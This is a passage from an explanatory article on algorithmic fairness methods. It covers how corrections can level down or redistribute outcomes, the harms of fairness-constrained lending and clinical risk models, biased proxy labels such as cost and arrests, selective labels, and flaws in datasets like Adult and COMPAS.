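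Dividing people by several attributes at once makes improvement harder. Maheshwari and colleagues combined four attributes in CelebA, which gives 16 groups, and trained networks to recognise smiling. Without correction, the false positive rate was 8% in the best-off group and 36% in the worst-off. FairGrad, a method that adjusts the groups' weights during training, raised these rates to 14% and 39%. Yet differential fairness, which measures the gap between groups, improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. The best-off group's loss is clear, but the worst-off group's loss and the improvement in differential fairness are small enough to be chance variation between runs.

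Sometimes the metric does reflect the damage. On written answers from people assessed for anxiety, FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 27% to 33% for one group and from 50% to 59% for another, and differential fairness also got worse. Some other cases that Maheshwari and colleagues count as levelling down are milder. In CelebA, one method raised the best-off group's false positive rate from 8% to 9% but lowered the worst-off group's from 36% to 34%, which most people would call an improvement.

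Their more worrying result is that the methods help less as the number of attributes grows. In CelebA, the best method raised the worst-off group's rate 26 points above the uncorrected network's with one attribute, but only 3 points with four. Each added attribute leaves fewer training examples per group, and the methods can't make up for the loss.

### In tabular data, one group usually gains

Chen and colleagues asked whether the same happens with tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders and employers typically hold. They built 44 tasks from five datasets and four kinds of model. The tasks included predicting income, reoffending, credit and healthcare needs. They applied eight methods, among them reweighting and a correction for equalized odds, and ran each one 20 times per task. In 32 of the tasks there was a single protected attribute, which gives 256 pairs of method and task:

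| | Significant rise | No significant change | Significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, unprivileged group | 164 | 84 | 8 |
| Selection rate, privileged group | 19 | 104 | 133 |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 142 | 103 | 11 |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 19 | 107 | 130 |

Many of these changes were large by a standard statistical measure. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's selection rate rose with a large effect in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. The privileged group's selection rate fell with a large effect in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 25.0% to 62.5%.

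"Large" here describes how consistently the corrected runs differ from the uncorrected ones, so a small but consistent change can count as large. The average changes were modest. With reweighting, the selection rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% in the privileged group and rose from 34.8% to 38.5% in the unprivileged group. True positive rates changed more, falling from 70.4% to 64.6% in the privileged group and rising from 60.5% to 66.1% in the unprivileged group.

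The pattern also held in the 12 tasks that combined two attributes to form four groups. Across 84 method-task pairs, the selection rate of the least privileged group rose significantly in 57 and fell in 4. The rate for the most privileged group fell in 41 and rose in 15. With images and text, Maheshwari and colleagues also found losses for the best-off group, but no consistent gain for the worst-off.

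Chen and colleagues call the pattern a zero-sum trade-off, and their study is good evidence that these methods usually redistribute benefits in tabular data. It doesn't rule out levelling down, because they counted gains and losses separately. With the equalized odds correction, the true positive rate fell significantly for the privileged group in 19 of 32 tasks and rose significantly for the unprivileged group in only 14. So in at least five tasks, the privileged group's rate fell significantly without a significant rise for the unprivileged group.

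Model capacity may explain the difference from image networks. The corrected tabular models still got 9% of their training records wrong on average, so the methods had errors to shift, and the groups' selection rates moved in the same directions on training and test data. But capacity probably doesn't explain everything, since Pfohl and colleagues also used records and found losses almost everywhere.

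The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues looked at how many people got the favourable decision, while Pfohl and colleagues looked at the quality of the predictions. The same correction can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, then lowers the cut-off to 45% for one group. More of that group's members get loans, including more of those who would repay, so its selection rate and true positive rate rise. But each additional borrower is more likely to default than repay, so the model's accuracy for the group falls.

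Whether the group has gained depends on how the decision affects its members. Nobody benefits when a network wrongly reports that they wear glasses, so accuracy is the natural measure of benefit for that task. Borrowers usually welcome a loan, but defaulting on it can leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

### What changes when the model can't use the protected attribute

When an experiment tests a fairness constraint on a trained model, the results reflect both the constraint and any flaws in the training. Yang, Chang and Chen separate the two in *Fairness May Backfire* (2026) by analysing ideal classifiers. Earlier experiments prompted their work. They cite one of these, *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that fairness methods may harm even the disadvantaged group.

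An ideal classifier uses each person's true probability of the outcome, given the permitted information, and selects everyone above a cut-off c, which depends on how serious each of the two kinds of error is. No training method can do better on average. Yang and colleagues limit the gap between two groups' rates and derive the best classifier within that limit. They call the group with the lower rate disadvantaged.

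If the model may use the protected attribute, the best way to approach statistical parity is to give each group its own cut-off:

advantaged group: c + λ / (the group's share of the population)

disadvantaged group: c − λ / (the group's share of the population)

λ is zero if the gap is already within the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring the gap within it. A positive λ raises the advantaged group's cut-off and lowers the disadvantaged group's, so the advantaged group's selection rate can't rise and the disadvantaged group's can't fall. Yang and colleagues proved the same for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A stricter limit can only move the two groups' rates further in these directions.

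Whichever rate the constraint targets, the disadvantaged group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate can't fall. Its precision can't rise and will usually fall, because lowering the group's cut-off adds people with lower probabilities than those already selected.

In many settings the model may not use the attribute. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. Two people with the same features then get the same decision whatever their group, and the cut-off can vary only with the features. For statistical parity, it becomes c + λν, where ν measures how typical a set of features is of the advantaged group:

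ν = (advantaged share among people with these features) / (advantaged share of the population) − (disadvantaged share among people with these features) / (disadvantaged share of the population)

The cut-off rises for people who look like the advantaged group and falls for those who look like the disadvantaged one. Some people, whom Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, look like the group they don't belong to. Because of them, a correction can move both groups in the same direction.

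A small example shows how. Imagine a college with unlimited places that admits everyone with a better than 50% chance of finishing. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and apart from group membership the college knows only which school they attended:

| School | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 100 | 55% |
| East | 200 | 200 | 80% |
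| West | 100 | 100 | 47% |
| South | 200 | 600 | 10% |

At first the college admits everyone from North and East, which gives 700 places to group A and 300 to group B. Then it has to equalise the selection rates.

If the college may use group membership, the best cut-offs are 55% for group A and 45% for group B. Group B's 100 applicants from West now get in. Group A's 500 applicants from North are exactly at their cut-off, so the college picks 200 of them at random. Each group ends up with 400 places.

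If the college may not use group membership, it has to treat everyone from the same school alike. East and West each have equal numbers of applicants from the two groups, so changing their treatment would not narrow the gap. Rejecting the 600 applicants from North leads to 60 fewer correct decisions on average, while admitting the 800 from South would lead to 640 fewer. The college therefore rejects everyone from North. In the formula, ν is 1.33 for North, so its cut-off reaches 55% when λ is 0.0375. At that point the cut-off for South has dropped only to 46%, far above its applicants' 10%.

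Each group ends up with 200 places. The gap is zero, as it was when the college could use group membership, but group B has 100 fewer places than before the correction. The masked candidates, members of group B from a school where most applicants belong to group A, lost those places. The correction would level down even with a perfect classifier.

Different numbers can reverse the result. If applicants from North had an 80% chance of finishing and those from South 45%, the correction that added the fewest errors would be to admit everyone from South. Both groups would then have 900 places, although 440 of the 800 newcomers would not finish. Yang and colleagues proved the general rule behind both examples. If all the people whose decisions change resemble the advantaged group, neither group's rate can rise, and if they all resemble the disadvantaged group, neither can fall. When both kinds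 of decision change, the outcome depends on the data, and tightening the limit can turn a group's gain into a loss or the reverse.

When the number of places is fixed, the two groups' selection rates can't both fall, because any place one group loses goes to the other. Closing a gap is riskier in decisions without a quota, such as referring patients or approving loans.

Toolkits offer both kinds of method. Some set separate cut-offs for each group, while others train the model under a fairness constraint, which in Fairlearn can work without data on group membership once the model is in use. A deployer that chooses constrained training to comply with the law also gives up the guarantee for the disadvantaged group.

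The theorem doesn't contradict the results on image networks, because it assumes true probabilities, which a network trained on limited photographs doesn't have. The network's errors on new images come from what it failed to learn, so it can get worse for both groups even if it can use the protected attribute. The theorem still helps a developer interpret such a loss. If a model that uses the attribute lowers the targeted rate for the disadvantaged group, the fault lies in the data or the training, and the developer shouldn't accept the loss as a necessary result of fairness. If the model can't use the attribute, the constraint may be responsible.

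### Is equality worth having for its own sake?

The degraded cancer test is plainly worse for patients. Philosophers disagree about whether it is better in any respect at all.

Levelling down closes a gap between groups by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is unjustified, or at least that nobody has shown why it would be justified. They call the field's usual practice "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian treats equality as the only thing that matters in a distribution, a position that few philosophers hold. Most developers adopt it without noticing, because a gap is easier to calculate than welfare. The philosophical objection to levelling down rests on the intuition that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and nobody benefits when a hospital closes a gap by making its test less accurate.

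They add that levelling down can insult the people it supposedly treats as equals. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). Access was now equal because neither Black nor white residents could use the pools, but the city had made it clear that it would rather have no pools than let them share.

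Their criticism also applies to part of many redistributions. In the college that could use group membership, group B gained 100 places and group A lost 300. Because places were unlimited, the college could have admitted the extra applicants from group B without taking any places from group A. That would have left a gap of 30 points instead of zero, but nobody would have been worse off. Some methods do work this way, improving outcomes only for the worse-off group. The criticism is much weaker when places are scarce, because the places one group loses then go to the other.

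An egalitarian can reply that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, it is unfair that a hospital is more likely to miss one patient's cancer than another's because of their group, and an equal rate of 80% removes that unfairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote researchers who see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher risk of prediction errors than others.

An egalitarian who gives this reply only has to accept that the degraded test is better in one respect. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can consistently say that 100 more missed cancers in every 1,000 outweigh the gain in fairness. This is a reasonable defence of equality as one value among several, but it doesn't justify software that minimises a gap without counting what each group loses.

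Equality can also be worth a sacrifice because of what it leads to. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute. Supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move because it was temporary and put pressure on the state to extend marriage to everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues think a developer could do something similar by holding back a model's performance for the advantaged group until the model also works for the other group. A hospital might likewise refuse to use the 90% and 80% test until its supplier improved it. The hospital would miss cancers in the meantime, so it would need a realistic prospect of a better test and a date by which to reconsider.

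## Can a fairness correction lead to the wrong treatment or the wrong loan?

A correction can harm a group even when it gives the group more loans or medical treatment. Some of the extra borrowers will default, and some of the extra patients will suffer side effects from a drug they didn't need.

### When an extra loan lowers the borrower's credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to borrowers after the bank decides. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default. People whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, a loan therefore changes the score on average by:

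75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is zero when p is 2/3. Below that point, a loan lowers the borrower's expected score.

The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even when a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers whose chance is between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make, so a fairness constraint that gets them one helps them. The constraint starts to do harm when it makes the bank lend to people whose chance of repaying is below 67%.

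Liu and colleagues draw this as an "outcome curve", which plots a group's average score change against the share of the group that gets a loan. Imagine a group of 1,000 people in five equal bands, with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30%. The bank lends to the safest band first:

| Selection rate | Repayment chance of the last band to get loans | Average score change in the group |
|---|---|---|
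| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | +11.25 |
| 80% | 45% | +1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −15 |

The curve rises to a peak at 40% and then falls, because each further borrower has less than a two-in-three chance of repaying. To maximise its profit, the bank would stop at 20%. Any rate between 20% and about 62% is better for the group. From 62% to 82%, scores still improve, but by less than they would at 20%, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At about 82% the average score does not change, and above that it falls, which they call active harm.

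Under statistical parity, the lending rate for the group in the table depends on the other group's size and lending rate. Suppose an unconstrained bank would lend to 90% of group B, and group B is much larger. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the rates is to leave group B almost alone and raise the smaller group's rate to nearly 90%, where its average score falls by almost 7 points. If the group in the table were the larger one, the bank would cut its lending to group B instead, and the group in the table would stay near 20%. Small minorities are therefore the most at risk of overlending.

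Equal opportunity compares lending rates only among people who would repay, and in some settings it raises lending to the disadvantaged group by less than parity does. But it can still raise lending too much, or even reduce it. Lending falls when the bank already lends to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's, which may happen if inequality within the disadvantaged group is wide. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither criterion is better for borrowers in every setting.

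They then used 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 to simulate lending to Black and white Americans. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, statistical parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it almost as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times the profit, neither criterion lowered the average. The bank then needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lent more cautiously to everyone, even under statistical parity.

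### How much depends on the assumptions

The scores and repayment rates in that simulation were real, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 were assumptions. The borrower's break-even point is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. A gain of 150 points for repaying would lower the break-even point to 50%, and far more of the extra loans would help. A gain of only 37.5 points would raise it to 80%, the same as the bank's, and every loan below the bank's cut-off would do harm.

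The comparison with an unconstrained bank also depends on the bank needing a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Liu and colleagues proved that, under this condition, such a bank never causes active harm. A lender that lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan would lend to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and it could lower a group's scores even without a fairness constraint.

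If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, it lends the group too little to begin with, and a fairness constraint that raises the group's approval rate is more likely to help. For example, an applicant whom the bank rates as 60% likely to repay, but whose actual chance is 75%, stands to gain from the loan. Underestimation is a good reason to use a fairness constraint, but the bank needs evidence that it is underestimating the group.

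The model also covers only one round of lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, keep the single round but examine how the changed scores affect the lender when borrowers return. They gave the lender's objective a fairness weight between 0 and 1, where fairness meant a lower rejection rate for the group rejected more often. In their simulation on credit data, with the same gain of 75 and loss of 150, for any weight below about 0.19, some higher weight would have reduced the lender's later losses, the rejection rate or both, without making either worse. Lending to someone just below the cut-off costs the lender little now, and the borrower may return as a better customer. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time.

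This advantage disappeared when fairness meant a smaller gap between the groups. The lender then also turned away white applicants, who were the majority, and it did best by ignoring fairness.

A lower rejection rate doesn't show that borrowers are better off. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues set the gain from repaying to zero, so that scores could only fall. A higher fairness weight then reduced Black applicants' average chance of repaying, yet the lender's accuracy improved because it correctly rejected borrowers whose scores had fallen after they defaulted. An auditor who checked only accuracy after deployment would record this harm as an improvement.

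In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated many rounds of lending in which applicants become less likely to apply if the lender keeps refusing people like them. A lender trained for equal opportunity met the criterion early and from then on lent as if its only goal were profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the researchers instead penalised the difference in average wealth between the groups, the wealth gap closed, nearly everyone got a loan, and the lender kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

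That is a good argument for examining a decision's results, but it doesn't answer Liu and colleagues. In this simulation, defaulting on a loan doesn't reduce a person's wealth, so lending to nearly everyone can't hurt borrowers.

### When a corrected score crosses a treatment threshold

Medical guidelines often specify the break-even point. Suppose that failing to treat a patient who will have a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating one who won't. Doctors should then treat everyone whose risk is above 10%. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives the general rule: if a missed case is c times as bad as a needless treatment, the best threshold is 1/(1 + c). If the benefits and harms of treatment are the same for every group, so is the threshold, even when risk is distributed differently within each group. But the rule works only if the scores are calibrated, so that a score of 10% means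 a risk of 10%.

Take two groups of patients with these true risks:

| Risk of a heart attack | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 8% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 30% | 1,400 | 200 |

With calibrated scores and a 10% threshold, doctors treat 90% of the people in group A who would have a heart attack, but only 30% of those in group B. A developer then retrains the model to satisfy equal opportunity. The least disruptive way is to change the scores closest to the threshold. Patients in group A with a 12% risk now get a score of 9%, patients in group B with an 8% risk get a score of 11%, and the true positive rate becomes 70% in both groups.

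Net benefit is a standard measure of whether such a change helps patients. Here it counts each treated patient who would have had a heart attack as 1, and subtracts 1/9 for each needless treatment:

Group A loses 120 − 880/9 = 22

Group B gains 80 − 920/9 = −22

Both groups are worse off by the same amount. Group B's net benefit has halved, from 44 to 22, even though its true positive rate has more than doubled. Judged by the rates alone, group B appears to have gained, whereas with levelling down the rates would show that nobody had.

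US heart disease guidelines use such thresholds. They recommend that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients with a ten-year risk of at least 7.5%, and high-intensity statins above 20%. Foryciarz et al. (2021), in *The Meaning of Thresholds*, explain that 7.5% is the risk above which the drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

The same team trained risk models on the records of 25,619 people from six US heart studies, with and without a penalty for unequal error rates. The penalty hardly affected how well the model ranked patients by risk. But among patients with a score of 20%, the actual risk was about 44% with the penalty and 19% without it. At a score of 7.5%, the actual risk was about 4% with the penalty and 6% without it. A doctor following the guideline would have failed to classify patients with a 30% or 40% risk as high-risk, and would have considered statins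 for some whose risk was only 5%. The test set had only about 2,560 people, so the 44% figure could be anywhere from 33% to 54%, but even 33% is far above 20%.

A much larger study, *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022), used insurance records of 5.8 million patients. It assumed that statins cut everyone's risk by 27.5% and measured net benefit for five racial and ethnic groups. Mild penalties for violating equalized odds did little or no damage and even improved calibration, but strong penalties reduced net benefit in every group. Strong penalties also made the scores bunch around the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.

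Adjusting the thresholds to allow for these errors recovered most of the lost benefit. But the groups' error rates then differed about as much as in the ordinary model, or more, which undid the fairness correction. Once both models had suitable thresholds, no penalised model gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary one. The ten-year rate of heart disease and stroke was 13.6% among Black patients and 8.3% among Asian patients. When base rates differ that much, a well-calibrated model will normally have unequal error rates.

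These results hold only if the records capture heart disease equally well in every group and there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. About 82% of the patients lacked a complete ten-year record, so Pfohl and colleagues had to give extra weight to those with complete ones. Both teams worked from past records, so they estimated the harm to patients rather than observed it.

A newer clinical study, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, tested three mitigation methods on models that predict who will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. All three improved the fairness metrics, but threshold adjustment often did so by raising error rates for every group compared.

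Recalibrating a model isn't always safe either. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, applying the same adjustment to all patients improved overall calibration but widened the differences between groups. Adjusting for each group separately avoids that but requires enough data on each one. When the heart disease team tried this, calibration improved at 7.5% but seemed to get worse for Black men at 20%, where there were few patients.

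A single calibration figure can also hide whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* notes that critics fault common measures for treating the two errors alike. An overestimate can lead to an unnecessary drug, and an underestimate to a missed treatment.

### Should welfare replace the gap as the test?

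A developer who wants to help a disadvantaged group can pursue that aim directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank decide how much profit it will give up, then choose the lending rate that raises the group's average score the most within that limit. In the example above, the bank would lend to 40% of the group, or as close to that as its budget allowed, whatever the rate in the other group. For medicine, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, paying particular attention to the group that benefits least. Either test would reveal a correction that raises a group's selection rate but leaves its members worse off.

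The main objection is that organisations seldom measure welfare. A credit score is a poor substitute, since a loan that pays for urgent surgery may be worth taking even if the borrower defaults. Averages can also hide severe losses for a few people. Palit and colleagues point out that suitable data are hard to get because credit records come from lenders who each used one acceptance rule, so the records can't show how people would have fared under another. Testing for long-term harm on real applicants would mean using rules that the lender expects to fail, which Palit and colleagues consider ethically indefensible.

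This objection is weaker for statins than for loans, because researchers have measured the benefits of statins in randomised trials. It also isn't a reason to prefer the usual metrics, because a bank that aims for equal selection rates already assumes that every extra loan is good for the person who gets it. The bank can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the people it accepted only because of the correction repay their loans.

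## What happens when the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one?

It is harder to establish whether a patient is ill than whether a borrower repaid a loan, and a hospital's records show only what its doctors have diagnosed. A diagnosis is therefore a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one. Anyone who calculates a true positive rate from these records assumes that the diagnoses are right.

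Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for treatment. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a diagnosis. In each group, the model selects 160 of the diagnosed patients and 80 of the other 800. The model meets statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity exactly.

Suppose the records are right for group A but wrong for group B. If doctors missed 100 cases in group B, the model selects those patients as rarely as anyone else without a diagnosis. If they instead diagnosed 50 healthy people, it selects those people as often as anyone else with a diagnosis.

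| | Both groups, according to the records | Group B in truth, if doctors missed 100 cases | Group B in truth, if 50 diagnoses are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients selected | 160 of 200 | 170 of 300 | 120 of 150 |
| Healthy patients selected | 80 of 800 | 70 of 700 | 120 of 850 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Precision | 67% | 71% | 50% |

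Medical records can hide untreated illness when diagnoses are missing and needless treatment when diagnoses are wrong. The toolkit receives the same data in both cases as it would if the diagnoses were accurate, so it gives the same result.

### How a correction can copy the error

Suppose the hospital has a better model, which selects 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed them. If doctors missed 100 cases in group B, the records make this model look unfair. It selects 150 of the 800 people in group B without a diagnosis, and 80 of those 150 are ill. Counting all 150 as false positives gives an apparent false positive rate of 19%, compared with 10% in group A.

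A developer who enforces equalized odds has to stop the model from selecting 70 of the 150, and the reported gap closes whichever 70 are dropped. Training will use features that distinguish diagnosed patients from undiagnosed ones, such as seldom visiting a doctor. If all 70 are ill, the result is the model in the table, which finds only 57% of group B's ill patients. If the 70 were chosen at random, about 37 would be ill.

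*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Wang and colleagues that reaches the same conclusion more generally. When label errors differ between groups, enforcing fairness on those labels can reduce both accuracy and fairness as measured against the true outcomes.

### Cost as a proxy for need

US health systems run care management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm for choosing these patients in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualify automatically, and doctors are prompted to consider enrolling those between the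 55th and 97th percentiles.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients were also more severely ill than white patients with the same score. Their blood pressure was higher and their diabetes was worse controlled, by margins that imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

A calibration check would have shown little difference in how well the score predicted cost for Black and white patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so equal costs did not mean equal health. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust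 of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the bias was in the costs themselves.

A test for statistical parity would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the threshold for automatic selection. The algorithm therefore selected white patients at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, which is below the four-fifths threshold and would have suggested bias against white patients. Equalising the selection rates would have taken places away from Black patients, who were already sicker than white patients with the same score.

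To estimate how many places the bias cost, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the conditions that patients actually had, whereas a working model has to predict them. The team therefore also trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

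| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

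The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same input data and training process and used no mitigation method. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy because it includes only recorded illnesses, so some bias may remain undetected.

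### Arrests as a proxy for crime

COMPAS predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years, which isn't the same as whether the defendant will commit another crime. The difference is clearest for drug offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often.

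Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) ran a real predictive policing algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, it would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes how such an error can grow. Police record more crime where they patrol more, and those records lead the algorithm to send them back to the same places.

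Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova also asked how ProPublica's comparison would change if white defendants in Broward County had reoffended as often as Black defendants but were less likely to be arrested for it. About 295 white defendants recorded as not reoffending would then have reoffended. If COMPAS had rated 23% of them higher risk, the same share as among other white defendants with no new arrest, the true positive rate for white defendants would fall from 52% to 46%, further below the 72% for Black defendants. Precision for white defendants would rise from 59% to 67%, passing the 63% for Black defendants.

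The hidden reoffenders could have had other scores, but in most possible cases the disparities would be larger than ProPublica reported. No distribution of their scores would make both error rates equal across the groups. This weakens a common reading of Chouldechova's equation, that the unequal error rates in Broward County were only a by-product of different reoffending rates. The equation still holds, but the recorded reoffending rates may differ from the true ones.

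Arrest records do not always exaggerate offending by Black people. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

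These data leave out crimes that nobody reported, so they can't show the full difference between offending and arrest. They suggest that arrest records may miss more Black offenders than white ones for assault and robbery, and more white offenders than Black ones for drugs. A developer who combines all arrests into one label can't tell which way the label is biased.

### People whose outcomes nobody knows

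The college in the earlier example tested its model on a year when it admitted everyone. In an ordinary year, it would know only what happened to the 700 people it selected. It could calculate precision, which was 70% in both groups, but not the true or false positive rate, because both depend on how many rejected applicants would have finished.

In what researchers call the problem of selective labels, past decisions determine whose outcomes anyone gets to see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant and so never learns whether they would have come to court or committed another crime if released. Lenders face the same problem with applicants they refuse, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic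 Decision Support* (2021) describes a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are visible only for the calls that staff decide to pursue.

The college could train a new model on its 700 past students and equalise the true positive rates among them. That wouldn't equalise the rates among all applicants, especially if the old model had missed capable people more often in one group. Bao and colleagues raise the same concern about bail, because racial differences in detention affect who ends up in the data.

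One standard remedy is to give extra weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. If the college always rejected applicants without a school certificate, it has no accepted applicants of that kind to weight. The researchers propose filling in the missing outcomes from decisions on which experts were consistent, which helps when the experts were right but otherwise preserves their mistake.

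The records often leave things out, such as something a judge noticed in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, researchers can then only put bounds on how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. A toolkit that reports one precise figure for the people with known outcomes hides that uncertainty.

### The data used to test fairness methods

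Much of the evidence for mitigation methods comes from a few public datasets. AI Fairness 360 comes with five: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and a US medical survey.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the original census records behind the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 survey. They found that the $50,000 threshold in its income label was unusually high, at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and most women by predicting that they earn $50,000 or less. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

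Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three mitigation methods. Achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy significantly more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Developers who rely on results from Adult may therefore underestimate how much accuracy they will lose elsewhere. The team also built replacement datasets from newer surveys covering every US state, and the methods' effects varied greatly from state to state. Even these newer data can't be used to test whether a correction would help the people surveyed, because an income survey doesn't record decisions made about them.

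The COMPAS dataset has faults besides the error in ProPublica's processing. Bao and colleagues point out that a tool for deciding whom to release before trial should predict what happens before trial, but the two-year label also counts arrests after the case has closed. They consider the dataset a poor test of fairness methods because nobody has the true outcomes to compare with the results. The German Credit dataset covers only 1,000 people, each labeled a good or bad credit risk.

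The medical survey task has the same flaw that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues describe the task as predicting people's healthcare needs, but the label is whether a person is a heavy user of care, so someone who needs a doctor and can't get to one counts as having low needs. Chen and colleagues' finding that mitigation usually redistributes benefits in tabular data depends partly on this label.

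Researchers still use the old datasets widely. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult, 37 that used German Credit and 30 that used COMPAS. *FairRF* (2026) and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used all three, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) used Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. Some researchers have begun to broaden their tests. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) adds one of the replacement datasets to Adult and COMPAS. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) replaces Adult and adds records of law students and business loans, but keeps COMPAS and the medical survey.

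Researchers still use COMPAS partly because they need to compare new methods with older ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS for this reason. Such results are a reasonable way to show that an algorithm does what its designer intended, but they are poor evidence that it would make court decisions fairer.

### How to test a label

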